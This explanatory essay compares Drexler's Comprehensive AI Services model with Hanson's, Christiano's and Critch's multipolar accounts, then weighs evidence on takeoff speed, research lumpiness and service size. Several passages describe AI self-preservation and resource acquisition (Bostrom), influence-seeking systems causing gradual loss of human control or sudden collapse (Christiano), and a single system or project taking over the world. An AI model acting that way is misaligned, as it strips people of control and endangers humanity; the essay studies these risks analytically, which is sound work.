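# Comprehensive AI Services compared with economic and multipolar scenarios of AI development

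## Four accounts of a world with many AI systems

Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) is a model of advanced artificial intelligence in which general capability consists of a growing collection of task-focused services, including the development of new services. K. Eric Drexler (2019) set out the model in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a book-length report for the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford. Between February 2019 and March 2021, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch published shorter pieces that also describe AI as spread across many systems and owners. All four writers are somewhat dissatisfied with an older picture in which one machine improves itself and takes over, but they disagree considerably about how people would fare in a world with many AI systems.

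### The older picture

The mathematician I. J. Good gave an early version of this worry in 1966. He reasoned that a machine that outdid every human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could build a better machine, which could build a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good saw that much would then depend on whether the machine was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Nick Bostrom developed the worry in *Superintelligence* (2014), arguing that capable systems with very different final goals would have much the same intermediate goals, such as preserving themselves and acquiring resources.

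The machine in this picture is a unified agent, a single AI system that pursues open-ended goals across many domains. Drexler and most writers of the time call it an AGI agent, after "artificial general intelligence". Its rise to power is called foom, a sudden, local burst of self-improvement that puts one initially small system ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson had argued about foom since 2008 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who then wrote on the same blog and took the prospect seriously. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson (2019) recalls Yudkowsky fearing that an AI so weak that few people had heard of it might innovate very fast and take over the world after a weekend.

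A foom is local as well as fast, meaning that one system pulls away while everyone else more or less stands still. If the whole AI industry sped up together, however steeply, that would not be a foom. Drexler thinks progress may become very fast, but he rejects the picture of a lone system racing ahead.

A future is unipolar if a single AI-enabled power dominates it, and multipolar if several such powers coexist and none dominates. A government with no rival would make the world unipolar even if it ran ten thousand separate AI services. Drexler considers automated AI research compatible with both strong and weak centralization, so CAIS is primarily a claim about how people organize AI capability rather than how many parties end up holding it.

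### Drexler's model of AI services

Drexler wrote his report as a series of online documents that he shared between December 2016 and November 2018, largely in response to discussions among people concerned with AI safety. He thought their models, which equated advanced AI with powerful agents, had diverged from the AI that engineers were building, such as systems for translation, image recognition, speech recognition and search. He proposed starting from these products and asking what would happen if they kept improving and multiplying until they covered every task.

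Drexler defines a service as a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. An AI service delivers a bounded result using bounded resources and time. Even a self-driving car fits this description, since its components provide perception, planning and guidance to one another. Large services use smaller ones, and some services only coordinate others. Drexler expects the resulting structure to be "neither atomized nor monolithic", which leaves open how large a typical service would be.

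Drexler's main example is language translation. A translation system takes in a text, produces a translation, and stops. Better translation might well require enormous knowledge, since a translator of technical and literary works benefits from knowing chemistry, history, psychology and engineering, and Drexler allows that the system could hold such knowledge at a superintelligent level. But if its developers optimize it for both quality and efficiency, they remove any computation that does not serve the translation at hand. So a system can know a great deal about the world without making plans about it. Drexler claims that broad knowledge *need not* lead to strategic behaviour, and a single clear case is enough to show that.

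Translation is an easy example, though, because the task has an obvious end and the client can provide nearly everything the system needs. Much of the work that people would most like to delegate, such as running a company, has no clear end. For such work, Drexler relies on people, with AI assistance, to break a broad aim into narrower tasks that do end.

The model also separates developing a system from using it. In humans, learning and doing are hard to separate. A surgeon, for example, learns by operating and uses what she has learned when she operates. Software developers routinely train a system, test it and then release a version that can stay fixed while thousands of copies run. Meanwhile, they collect data from those copies and train a successor. Drexler gives the example of self-driving cars, where a central development process can learn from millions of miles of driving a day, far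 more than any one car could experience. With development kept separate, a translation service doesn't need to contain the system that built it. A unified agent, by contrast, contains its own means of improvement and rewrites itself as it acts. Keeping a product fixed also has the practical advantage that people deploy the same version they tested.

Drexler proposes that an intelligence explosion would come from automating AI research and development, rather than from finished products improving themselves. He assumes that advances in AI will allow people to automate and speed up all human tasks, a little at a time. Those tasks include the AI research that nobody has yet automated, so each gain in AI makes the next one easier. Drexler could cite early cases from 2017, in which researchers used machine learning to search for better neural network designs and training methods. People still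 had to define the search space, and he expected them to go on doing so for some time.

The inference is sound as far as it goes, but its first premise is stipulated for readers who already take advanced AI seriously, and its conclusion doesn't specify what kind of system does the automated research. One unified agent running an entire laboratory would satisfy it as well as a thousand separate tools would. Drexler therefore needs a further argument, which he bases on the nature of the work. AI research includes designing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for network architectures and designing chips. These jobs are only loosely connected, and none requires universal competence. Combining them in one autonomous agent would make the engineering harder and, he believes, would not improve performance. Skeptics of CAIS will usually object to this step, since the argument fails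 if one large system does the combined work much more efficiently than many small ones.

Recursive improvement in this model happens across the whole body of technology, not within any one machine. Peter McCluskey, a commentator quoted in Hanson (2019), *How Lumpy AI Services?*, wrote that Drexler removes the "self-" from recursive self-improvement. Drexler sees no obvious limit to the pace of this improvement, and he expects familiar dangers such as criminal use and economic disruption to arrive sooner than people think. As automation advances, people's work shifts from writing and testing the systems to describing what they want and judging the results.

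The model also allows for agents. A client may want a system that plans and acts in the world, and a sufficiently complete set of development services could build one. Drexler argues that AI development can produce such agents but does not depend on them. People had thought powerful unified agents were unavoidable, either because self-improving AI would turn into one or because the advantages of having one would be irresistible. He answers the first argument with the account of automated research just described. In response to the second, he argues that buyers value AI for concrete work, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and that if services already cover all such work, a risky self-modifying agent adds little that anyone would pay for.

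He concedes that CAIS would make unified agents easier to build, that no bright line separates a safe service from an unsafe agent, and that so many people want to build AGI that someone probably will unless others actively prevent it. He hopes such an agent would arrive late, in a world that already has highly capable AI services, including services for security. His optimism depends on this order, because a dangerous agent that appeared before the security services would find a world much like the one in the older picture.

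In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, slides for a workshop in Puerto Rico on 3 January 2019, Drexler (2019) called the model "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive", and a chapter of the report explains how it is both. Drexler describes how developers already work and recommends that they continue, because separate components, competing systems and independent checks make AI easier to control. He calls this overlap fortunate, since developers adopt safety measures more readily when the measures fit the direction the field is already taking. If leading companies turned to building unified agents, that would count against Drexler's forecast but not his advice, which might even become more urgent.

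### Hanson, Christiano and Critch

Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, replied to Drexler on 14 February 2019 and was sympathetic to his argument. Both men deny that AI will come in large lumps, though Hanson is thinking mainly of innovations and Drexler of tasks. Hanson bases his expectations on economic history, in which most innovation has been small, incremental and spread across many industries and places, and sharing has let most of the world gain even from the largest advances. He compares the fear of one all-powerful AI with Marx and Engels' prediction that capitalism would end in a few giant firms, which he notes most scholars no longer accept. He acknowledges that AIs more useful than humans might earn more, save more and eventually own most capital together. Still, he saw little reason for alarm at the time, and in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview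 of September 2019, he said it was the wrong moment to put much effort into AI risk because people would know more about the problem later.

Christiano works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he set out to replace the "stereotyped image" of a malicious system that catches its creators by surprise. He asks what would go wrong if AI were widely used and researchers had failed to solve *intent alignment*, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their operators want. He answers that society would come to pursue proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what people care about, until human intentions no longer steered its course. He calls this going out "with a whimper". Some systems would also seek influence, tending to preserve and expand their own power whatever their final goal, and they may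 cause a sudden collapse, which he calls going out "with a bang".

Christiano says that if progress were fast enough, his expectations would resemble the older picture, because AI would have less time to spread. The same basic problems would then occur inside one AI laboratory instead of across the world.

Critch (2021) published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* in March of that year for researchers who study threats to human survival. The essay tells several stories in which humanity dies out although no single human or machine is the cause. In the best known, companies automate their management and engineering because those that don't fall behind their competitors. The companies come to trade mostly with one another, and eventually use up resources that humans need and machines do not. A robust agent-agnostic process is a process among many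 agents that tends to continue whichever agents carry out its steps, and Critch's main example is competitive pressure to produce. He tells slow and fast versions and asks readers not to focus on the speed. He grants that a single dominant power could do similar damage, but suspects that competition makes such an outcome more likely because it favours whoever produces fastest.

The four authors seldom responded to one another directly. Hanson responded to Drexler in February 2019. On 10 April he responded to Christiano, objecting that economists' research on hired agents does not support Christiano's fear. Christiano's essay does not discuss Drexler's report, and Critch's text cites none of the other three authors. Any contrast between Drexler and Christiano, or between Drexler and Critch, is therefore inferred from their separate writings.

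Drexler concluded that the problem of what advanced AI systems might choose to do is relatively tractable, which shifts attention to what people will do with them. People largely set both Christiano's proxies and Critch's competing companies in motion for ordinary reasons, and neither story requires a unified agent. If the stories are plausible, a world of many AI systems can be unsafe even without such an agent. The four accounts also start from different units of analysis, which partly explains why their conclusions differ.

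| Account | Basic unit | Force that drives change | Outcome feared or expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler, January 2019 | The bounded AI service | Automation of AI research and development | Services for every task at a superintelligent level; misuse and disruption are likelier than a runaway agent |
| Hanson, February and April 2019 | The firm or paid agent in a market | Many small innovations, widely shared | Broad economic gains; AIs may come to own most capital |
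| Christiano, March 2019 | The AI system trained on a measurable objective | Optimization by trial and error | Gradual loss of human control, perhaps followed by sudden collapse |
| Critch, March 2021 | The process that runs through many agents | Competitive pressure, above all to produce | Human extinction without any single responsible agent |

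## Does AI progress come in large or small steps?

Innovation lumpiness is the degree to which total progress comes from a few large advances instead of many small ones. If AI research is very lumpy, one team could find something that puts it far ahead of everyone else. If it isn't, rivals should stay fairly close, since each adds only a little to what the others know. Hanson thinks AI research is about as lumpy as other research, which is to say not very, and this is his main reason for doubting a local foom. His argument goes roughly as follows:

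1. Most of the value in past innovation came from many small advances by many firms in many places.
2. Large ideas need many small, complementary ones before they work well.
3. Innovators sell, publish or leak what they find, so most of the gains spread.
4. AI research resembles other research in these respects.
5. Therefore no single AI project will pull far ahead of the rest.

Hanson bases his claim about past innovation on the economics literature. In his interview with AI Impacts, he recalled a record of the best railway locomotive at each date since about 1800. It has visible jumps, but even the largest are a small fraction of the total improvement. This is partly because a powerful new engine is of limited use until people have improved the track and the brakes, and the wait for these smaller, complementary inventions spreads out the gain from the engine. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano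 On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates Hanson's view with a similar chain of inventions, from gears to the steam engine to the railway.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this question in 2008, in blog posts with titles such as "Hard Takeoff" (Yudkowsky) and "Shared AI Wins" (Hanson). Yudkowsky mainly attacked the premise that AI research resembles other research. He argued that all past inventors had ordinary human brains, which their inventions did not improve. A steam engine, for example, did not make its inventor more intelligent. An AI able to improve its own design would use each gain in ability to make further improvements.

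Eliezer Yudkowsky compared AI self-improvement to a pile of uranium. If each fission causes slightly less than one further fission on average, the reaction dies away, and if it causes slightly more than one, the reaction grows exponentially. The physicists who built the first reactor in 1942 added material layer by layer, and one more ordinary layer made the reaction self-sustaining. So a record of small steps does not by itself rule out a sudden change.

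Yudkowsky also appealed to human evolution. Human brains have much the same parts as chimpanzee brains, and the two species shared an ancestor only a few million years ago, yet only humans build cities. Hanson thinks instead that several modest changes to the brain made language and culture possible, and that people then accumulated small discoveries by copying one another. He told AI Impacts that evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains could change his view.

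They also disagreed about whether AIs of different designs could easily exchange what they had learned. Yudkowsky doubted it, and thought one AI might therefore improve while the others gained nothing. Hanson replied that new technologies usually start out in many incompatible forms and then settle on common standards. Hanson's view has held up better so far, since most large language models use the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017.

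Yudkowsky later offered AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. DeepMind announced the program in 2017. It learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without using the strategy people had built up over centuries, and became stronger than the earlier versions that had beaten human champions. Hanson answered that one large earthquake should not much change anyone's estimate of how large earthquakes usually are, although two in a row would be stronger evidence. He accepts that AlphaGo was a large step, but thinks it fits the pattern of the previous seventy years of computing. His reply is fair about a single observation, but it assumes that AI discoveries come from the same distribution as before, and Yudkowsky's argument about self-improvement is a reason to doubt that.

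### Citations and historical jumps

Hanson proposed using citations to test whether AI research is unusually lumpy, reasoning that larger advances should attract more citations. Researchers had already divided each paper's citation count by the average for its discipline and year, and found that the resulting distribution was nearly the same in most disciplines, with many little-cited papers and a few highly cited ones. Hanson inferred that progress is about equally lumpy across disciplines, and he expected recent machine learning to fit the pattern.

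The uniformity could also mean that citations are a poor measure of the size of an advance. Perhaps scientists cite papers according to their rank within the field, so the best paper of the year gets the same share of citations whether it is a revolutionary or a modest advance. Hanson considered this possibility and thought it unlikely.

*Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. It found that when a field publishes a great many papers, its most-cited papers tend to stay the most cited, because new papers have trouble getting noticed. In electrical engineering, according to ZME Science, the top 1% of papers received around 9% of all citations when the field produced about 10,000 papers a year, and almost 17% once it passed 100,000 a year. That share would not change if citations were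 distributed the same way in every field and year. Machine learning is now a very large field, so its citations would probably be concentrated even if its discoveries were all small. Citation data therefore support Hanson less than he supposed, and they don't support Yudkowsky much either.

A more direct approach is to look for jumps in the technologies themselves. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports such a search across 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the temperature at which materials superconduct. For each trend, the researchers extended the earlier line or exponential curve and calculated how many years of progress at the earlier rate each jump equaled. Ten events clearly produced jumps of more than 100 years' progress. Another 53 produced jumps that were smaller or stood out less clearly from a noisy trend.

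The first nuclear weapons were the most dramatic case. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from roughly half the power of TNT by weight to twice its power. In 1945, nuclear weapons raised this to about 4,500 times.

On average, large and clear jumps accounted for 14% of the total progress in a trend. This favours Hanson, particularly as the researchers had picked many of the trends because they suspected a jump. The two trends in AI, chess and image recognition, had no substantial jumps, although two is a very small sample. But Grace concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, and noticed that they often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in fourteen of those a sharp change coincided with a jump.

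Some of the jumps also came from gradual progress. Early aeroplanes improved steadily in speed and range, but none could cross the Atlantic non-stop until 1919. The first plane to do so crossed about four times as fast as the best passenger liner. Something similar could happen in AI if a system improves gradually at every part of a job but becomes useful only when it can do the whole job. Hanson's premise can therefore be true of research even if the effects of that research arrive suddenly.

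### Many tools and teams

Drexler also expects no single system to get far ahead of the others, but his argument does not depend on discoveries being small. He expects many loosely connected tools to share the work of automated AI research, in which case a large improvement to one tool would leave the others unchanged.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example that supports this. Suppose training a model requires two processes, each accounting for half of the computing cost. Even if an AI made one of them free, the total cost would only halve, and further progress would require improving the other. So Drexler could allow for large jumps in individual tools and still expect AI as a whole to advance fairly evenly.

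Even if Drexler is right that research will stay divided in this way, one company could own all the tools. The argument therefore does little to rule out a single laboratory outgrowing the rest of the world, though it does count against a single machine doing so.

### From small steps to a large lead

Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that human-level AI was probably at least a century away and perhaps several, a forecast he based on his view of step size. He reasoned that if AI could arrive in a single step after an average wait of two centuries, it would have about a 0.5% chance of arriving in any given year, including the next. If it required many small steps, the wait might be 10% longer or shorter than expected, but AI would be very unlikely to arrive much earlier than that.

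This reasoning depends on progress being fairly steady as well as coming in small steps. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Hanson's forecast is best read as a well-informed skeptic's view in 2019. His claim about the size of the steps could still be right, because small steps can add up to a large change if they come quickly.

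Speed also affects whether one project can dominate. A project's lead over a rival is the rate of progress multiplied by the time lag between them:

lead = rate of progress × time lag

Faster progress can widen the gap between AI developers even if nobody makes an unusually large discovery. Suppose the best models gain 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale on which the research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests. (Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025.) A rival four months behind would trail by 5 points. If progress sped up to 60 points a year and the rival stayed four months behind, it would trail by 20 points.

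The estimates of Cunningham and colleagues imply that a tenfold increase in training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, corresponds to a gain of about 15 points. The table uses this figure to convert each lead into a compute advantage. In the last row, the rival's lag in time shrinks as progress accelerates.

| Rate of progress | Time lag | Lead | Equivalent advantage in training compute |
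|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points a year | 4 months | 5 points | About 2 times |
| 60 points a year | 4 months | 20 points | About 22 times |
| 60 points a year | 1 month | 5 points | About 2 times |

The main disagreement is over whether a faster pace would leave the leader four months ahead or shrink its lead to one month. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a leader could keep a long enough lead to matter. By a soft takeoff he meant a change like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster and spread over many projects. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder take over the world. Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30% chance that a single project would gain such an advantage even in a soft takeoff.

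He began by claiming that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest nation could have defeated the entire world of thirty years earlier. If history ran 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years would give the same advantage.

People often objected that such a project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo answered with a simple model in which each project can use every public discovery and its own secret ones. The project with the most secrets then has more to work with than any rival, even if the others together discover far more. He thought a company might keep its secrets long enough, noting that the Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project but still needed four more years to build its own bomb.

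The numbers in his main scenario are slightly inconsistent. The leader's advantage shrinks to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. But at his estimate of 10 to 100 times the speed, six months is equivalent to only 5 to 50 years. Unless the pace had risen above his estimate, much of that range falls short of the thirty years he thought sufficient.

Kokotajlo himself found a more serious mistake, and withdrew the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The same happens if every project keeps all its discoveries to itself. If instead only 10% of the leader's new ideas come from its own work and 90% are public, it is as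 if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance between them grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks greatly.

Much of Hanson's conclusion still holds after the correction, but it depends more on discoveries being shared than on progress coming in small steps. The last row of the table is the better guide if most of the acceleration comes from discoveries that everyone can use, while the middle row is closer if the leader's own AI systems produce most of it and the company keeps the results private.

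Kokotajlo still thought that a corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive advantage. According to him, Christiano found such an advantage plausible for a major nation but not for a company. One commenter on *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* noted that leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, which may not speed up along with the technology. Secrets would then last for more of the race than they used to. Kokotajlo agreed that this would matter but was unsure whether it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of leads.

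### Whether research feedback sustains itself

A jump from 15 to 60 points a year would need a cause, and the usual candidate is AI that speeds up AI research. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this feedback would be strong enough to keep progress accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. They express the condition with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. Three quantities, multiplied together, must exceed one:

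return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to better algorithms > 1

This is the same kind of threshold as in Yudkowsky's uranium pile analogy. When the value is below one, each round of improvement contributes too little to the next for the acceleration to continue.

They use a value of about 1 for the return to research, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They use about 6.5 for the response of capability to better algorithms, measuring capability as the exponential of the Epoch index. The response of research productivity to capability must then be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so a model one index point better than the last would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

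The available evidence suggests a lower figure. In early 2025, the productivity benefit was not clearly above zero. After the index had risen 16 points, Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. If the gain was steady, it compounded at about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gains, in which case the true figure would be lower still.

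But 9% is an average over a period in which the benefit was rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would amount to about 19% per point, which is above the threshold. The threshold could also be too high. The paper cites another estimate in which algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research inputs still triple, the same formula then gives a threshold of about 7%, which is below even the 9% average. However, if total research inputs are growing faster than the calculation assumes, the return to research is smaller and the threshold is higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

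Two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026), a research organization that measures the abilities of AI systems. They could not rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. Forecasters surveyed by METR in August 2025 thought such an acceleration was plausible but unlikely. Experts gave a median 20% chance, and forecasters with strong track records 8%, that effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. That would raise growth on the index from 15 points a year to about 45.

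Acceleration can come from the whole economy rather than a single laboratory. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulated an economy in which AI does all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth became explosive within six years because discoveries in one sector helped research in others and higher output paid for more research. Rivals can share gains that spread through the economy more easily than gains inside one company.

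However, rivals cannot share computers as easily as ideas. Cunningham and colleagues expect that even small differences in technical skill between companies could turn into large differences in power during an acceleration. They also discuss evidence that recent algorithms have helped most at very large scale. In an extreme version, a model's capability equals its training compute multiplied by either the quality of its algorithms or the compute again, whichever is smaller. If two laboratories used the same algorithms, and these were good enough that compute was the smaller factor for both, the one with twice the compute would have four times the capability. The evidence may partly reflect what researchers were looking for, since companies already buying more computers every year had little reason to search for algorithms that work well on a few.

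## How large is an efficient AI service?

Task lumpiness is the degree to which one system does a wide set of tasks more efficiently than several separate systems would. Suppose a company wants AI for translation, bookkeeping and legal research. If these tasks are lumpy, one system that does all three will be much cheaper or better than three specialized systems. If they aren't, the specialized systems will do about as well, and Drexler's world of many bounded services becomes more likely.

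Innovation lumpiness is about how progress arrives over time, whereas task lumpiness is about how wide a range of tasks one product can efficiently perform at a given moment. Either can be high while the other is low.

| | Separate systems do the tasks about as efficiently | One system does many tasks much more efficiently |
|---|---|---|
| **Many small advances** | Office software, with separate programs for email, spreadsheets and accounts that each get a little better every year | A general language model that improves steadily at translation, programming and research |
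| **A few large advances** | AlphaGo Zero, a large jump in the skill of a program that only plays Go | Foom, in which a breakthrough lifts one system above everyone else at nearly everything |

A language model that improves steadily is a difficult case for Drexler. Hanson's evidence about small innovations doesn't rule it out, because a thousand small improvements could all go into the same very broad system.

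### Large firms and large services

Hanson's reply to Drexler, *How Lumpy AI Services?*, attributed the safety of Drexler's model to the narrow scope of its services, since a service with a narrow task is unlikely to take over the world to complete it. The critics Hanson had read agreed with Drexler that people can see and control what passes between services more easily than what happens inside one. But they expected large services to be more efficient, and thought some might be broad enough to be dangerous if they had the wrong values.

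Hanson saw the same assumption in the old fear of giant firms. People feared these firms partly because of market power and political corruption, but they also assumed that very large firms were more efficient. Economists study efficiency by asking when a firm should make something itself and when it should buy it. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist because using a market has costs, such as finding a supplier and negotiating a contract. A firm therefore grows until doing one more job itself costs as much as buying it. Oliver Williamson later examined which contracts cause the most trouble. For example, a supplier that builds a machine useful to only one customer has little bargaining power once it has paid for the machine. Having one owner for both businesses avoids this problem.

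Hanson's own summary is that firms do better to make things that need close coordination with their central decisions, or that are hard to buy under an ordinary contract. Otherwise, smaller tends to be more efficient. He thought people who expected one huge AI were repeating two familiar mistakes: overestimating how easily firms can become huge, and overestimating how easily programmers can build a large system without much internal structure. He complained that writers on AI risk treated the history of business and software as largely irrelevant. (He also wanted governments to stop favouring large technology firms.)

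The history is a reasonable starting point, but the economics of firms is more useful for predicting who will own AI services than how broad each service will be. The transaction costs Coase described arise between parties with separate interests. A company doesn't need to negotiate or enforce contracts between services it owns, so a giant firm could run thousands of narrow services, and a tiny firm could rent a single very broad one.

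Human specialization is also a doubtful guide to the efficient size of an AI service. People specialize partly because each person needs years to learn a trade and can practise only one at a time. A developer can train a model once and run a million copies, which spreads the cost of broad training over all of them. The analogy does hold in one respect, because a job that is hard to describe in a contract will probably be hard to describe to a separate AI service too.

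### Drexler's case against unified agents

Drexler claims that a unified agent would add little to a full set of services. He bases this on the assumptions that no single service will need every competence and that meeting new demands will require some way of adding competences. In CAIS, the development services add them.

A complete set of services would also include one that coordinates the others and gives the user a single, seamless interface. Drexler therefore said that the "C" in CAIS, for "comprehensive", is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI. On this definition, an AGI agent can't do a wider range of tasks than CAIS, so the dispute is about cost and quality, where Drexler thought services had the advantage. As with automated research, he thought combining everything in one autonomous system would take extra work for no clear gain.

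But the first assumption doesn't imply that leaving out unneeded abilities saves much. Drexler's ideal translator knows chemistry, history and engineering, and a good legal assistant would need much of the same knowledge. If most of the cost of AI lies in what tasks have in common, developers of separate systems pay for it repeatedly. Drexler could answer that services would share components, as a self-driving car and a warehouse robot might share a vision system. That is a good answer if the shared component is a modest part of each service, but if it is nearly the whole service, the result starts to look like one broad system with many uses.

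### Objections from Shah, Ngo and McCluskey

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, wrote a widely discussed summary of Drexler's report and added an objection based on end-to-end training, in which developers train one network to go from raw input to final result instead of building a separate part for each stage. Shah thought deep learning had shown that end-to-end training beats structured approaches wherever developers can use it. It had already done so in computer vision and language processing, and robotics seemed to be going the same way. He expected CAIS to arrive first because structured systems need less computation, but he thought a single AGI agent would do better at most tasks once somebody could build one.

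In his report, Drexler doubted that developers could efficiently train one undifferentiated system on everything from witty conversation to driving, given that researchers were struggling to transfer skills even between similar video games. He also thought separate training could be more thorough. A child chasing a ball is rare on roads but common in playgrounds, so a car trained only on driving might not learn to expect one. A component trained to understand people in many settings could supply that knowledge.

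The playground example supports broad training at least as well as it supports separate components, because a single model trained on roads, playgrounds and everything else would also have seen the child. The argument from video games was stronger in 2019, but it depended on transfer remaining difficult.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, discussed CAIS with Drexler before publishing *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Thinking Complete, 2019). He argued that many complex tasks don't divide neatly. To write his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and keep revising it as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the essay.

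Ngo accepted that an advanced AI might have distinct parts, but he objected to requiring that people specify or even understand what those parts do and how they connect. He thought a system built that way would lose to one that learned its own internal organization, because we don't know what the best organization is. And if any useful part counted as a service, we could call each lobe of the human brain a service, but we couldn't infer from that whether the whole person was safe.

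Ngo also pointed out that people use mostly the same mental faculties for different tasks. If AI services need similar faculties, combining them would probably be more efficient, particularly if the combined system could pick up new tasks quickly without retraining. Wei Dai made a related point in the discussion under Shah's summary. A service that predicts how disruptive a new technology will be can't learn much from past cases, because the technology is new. The service might need a general reasoner, and anyone who had one could use it in place of many narrow services.

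Drexler's report partly answers Ngo by arguing that engineers build components that already work and then combine them, so nobody has to take a unified mind apart. A system that needs vision and planning will contain a vision component and a planning component. This is a fair description of how engineers build a self-driving car, but it is less helpful for writing an essay, because nobody has a working "understand the idea" component. Ngo also expected that combining services for new tasks would require an overseer with a broad understanding of the world. He guessed that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services as well, which raises the same question of how efficiently the work can be divided.

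In Bayesian Investor's *Drexler on AI Risk* (2019), Peter McCluskey worried that having people divide up a goal and check each part, as Drexler wanted, could cause delays. His example was an AI told to cure cancer. Left alone, it might misjudge what people would approve of and propose something like uploading patients' minds to computers. McCluskey thought that human involvement might delay a cure by anything from hours to months. He expected most people to accept such a delay for the sake of safety, and he couldn't think of a realistic case in which it would create a strong incentive to use a unified agent, but he found the cancer example "close enough to be unsettling".

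Drexler had already argued that basic research needs little human checking, since its results don't directly affect the world, and that in applications human guidance is part of what makes the service useful. The point about applications is convincing when customers need that guidance to tell whether they are getting what they want, but weaker when the AI's judgment is good enough that a check rarely changes anything. McCluskey suggested watching whether developers find that they must give their systems broad goals to compete, which would mean something is wrong with the CAIS model.

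### When a specialist pays for itself

Some simple arithmetic shows why the efficient size of a service can differ from task to task. Suppose a general model already does a task acceptably for $0.10 a call, where a call is one request. A specialist that does the task equally well would cost $3 million to train and $0.01 a call to run. The specialist saves $0.09 on each call, so it pays for itself after

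$3,000,000 ÷ $0.09 ≈ 33 million calls.

A translation website with a million calls a day would recover the money in about five weeks. A law firm with 10,000 calls a year would need more than 3,000 years. The answer also changes a great deal with the price of the general model and the cost of making the specialist, as these invented figures show:

| Cost of making the specialist | General model, per call | Specialist, per call | Calls needed to break even |
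|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | $0.10 | $0.01 | 33 million |
| $3 million | $0.02 | $0.01 | 300 million |
| $30,000 | $0.10 | $0.01 | About 333,000 |

A cheaper general model makes fewer specialists worth building. More become worthwhile again if developers don't have to train each one from scratch, as in the last row. *orthogonality is expensive*, a discussion of a post by Beren, presents the same trade-off in general terms: full generality is very costly, and specialized systems can exploit patterns that recur in their work. The performance lost or money spent for each increase in generality would then determine whether the future has one fully general system, several, or a great many narrow ones.

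### Foundation models

A foundation model is a large model that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks, either by fine-tuning it (training it further on examples of the task) or by giving it written instructions. This approach was just becoming popular for language when Drexler's report appeared. OpenAI published GPT-2, an early general language model, a month later.

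Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, argued in 2023 that the report had missed the importance of these models. Many readers had pictured developers automating the economy one task at a time, training a new system from scratch for each. That is affordable when training is cheap, but extremely wasteful when an adequate model takes 10^25 calculations to train. He imagined that automating any one task from scratch would cost $1 trillion, but that a developer could instead spend $999 billion on general intelligence and then $1 billion adapting it to each task. The first task costs the same either way, but a hundred tasks would cost $100 trillion from scratch and only about $1.1 trillion with the general model.

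In this example, high task lumpiness also makes innovation look lumpier, because almost no tasks are worth automating until the general model exists, and then almost all of them are. Barnett thought real progress would be less abrupt, since generality comes in degrees and each version of GPT had been more general than the last. Even so, he expected automation to spread much faster than the task-by-task picture suggested. He still expected some specialization because, as in the cost example, a developer who has adapted a model to translation will want to shrink it to make it cheaper to run. A model that ran a company, though, might be worth keeping as general as possible.

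Drexler reviewed his own report the same year. He said he had imagined specialized systems providing specialized services, but language models had shown how one general technology could translate, summarize, write programs and answer medical questions. He conceded that these models considerably, though not decisively, weakened his argument about the complexity of unified agents, and that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. But he still thought CAIS described the world well. People were using general models in focused roles, and he knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be more valuable than an equally capable arrangement of task-focused ones.

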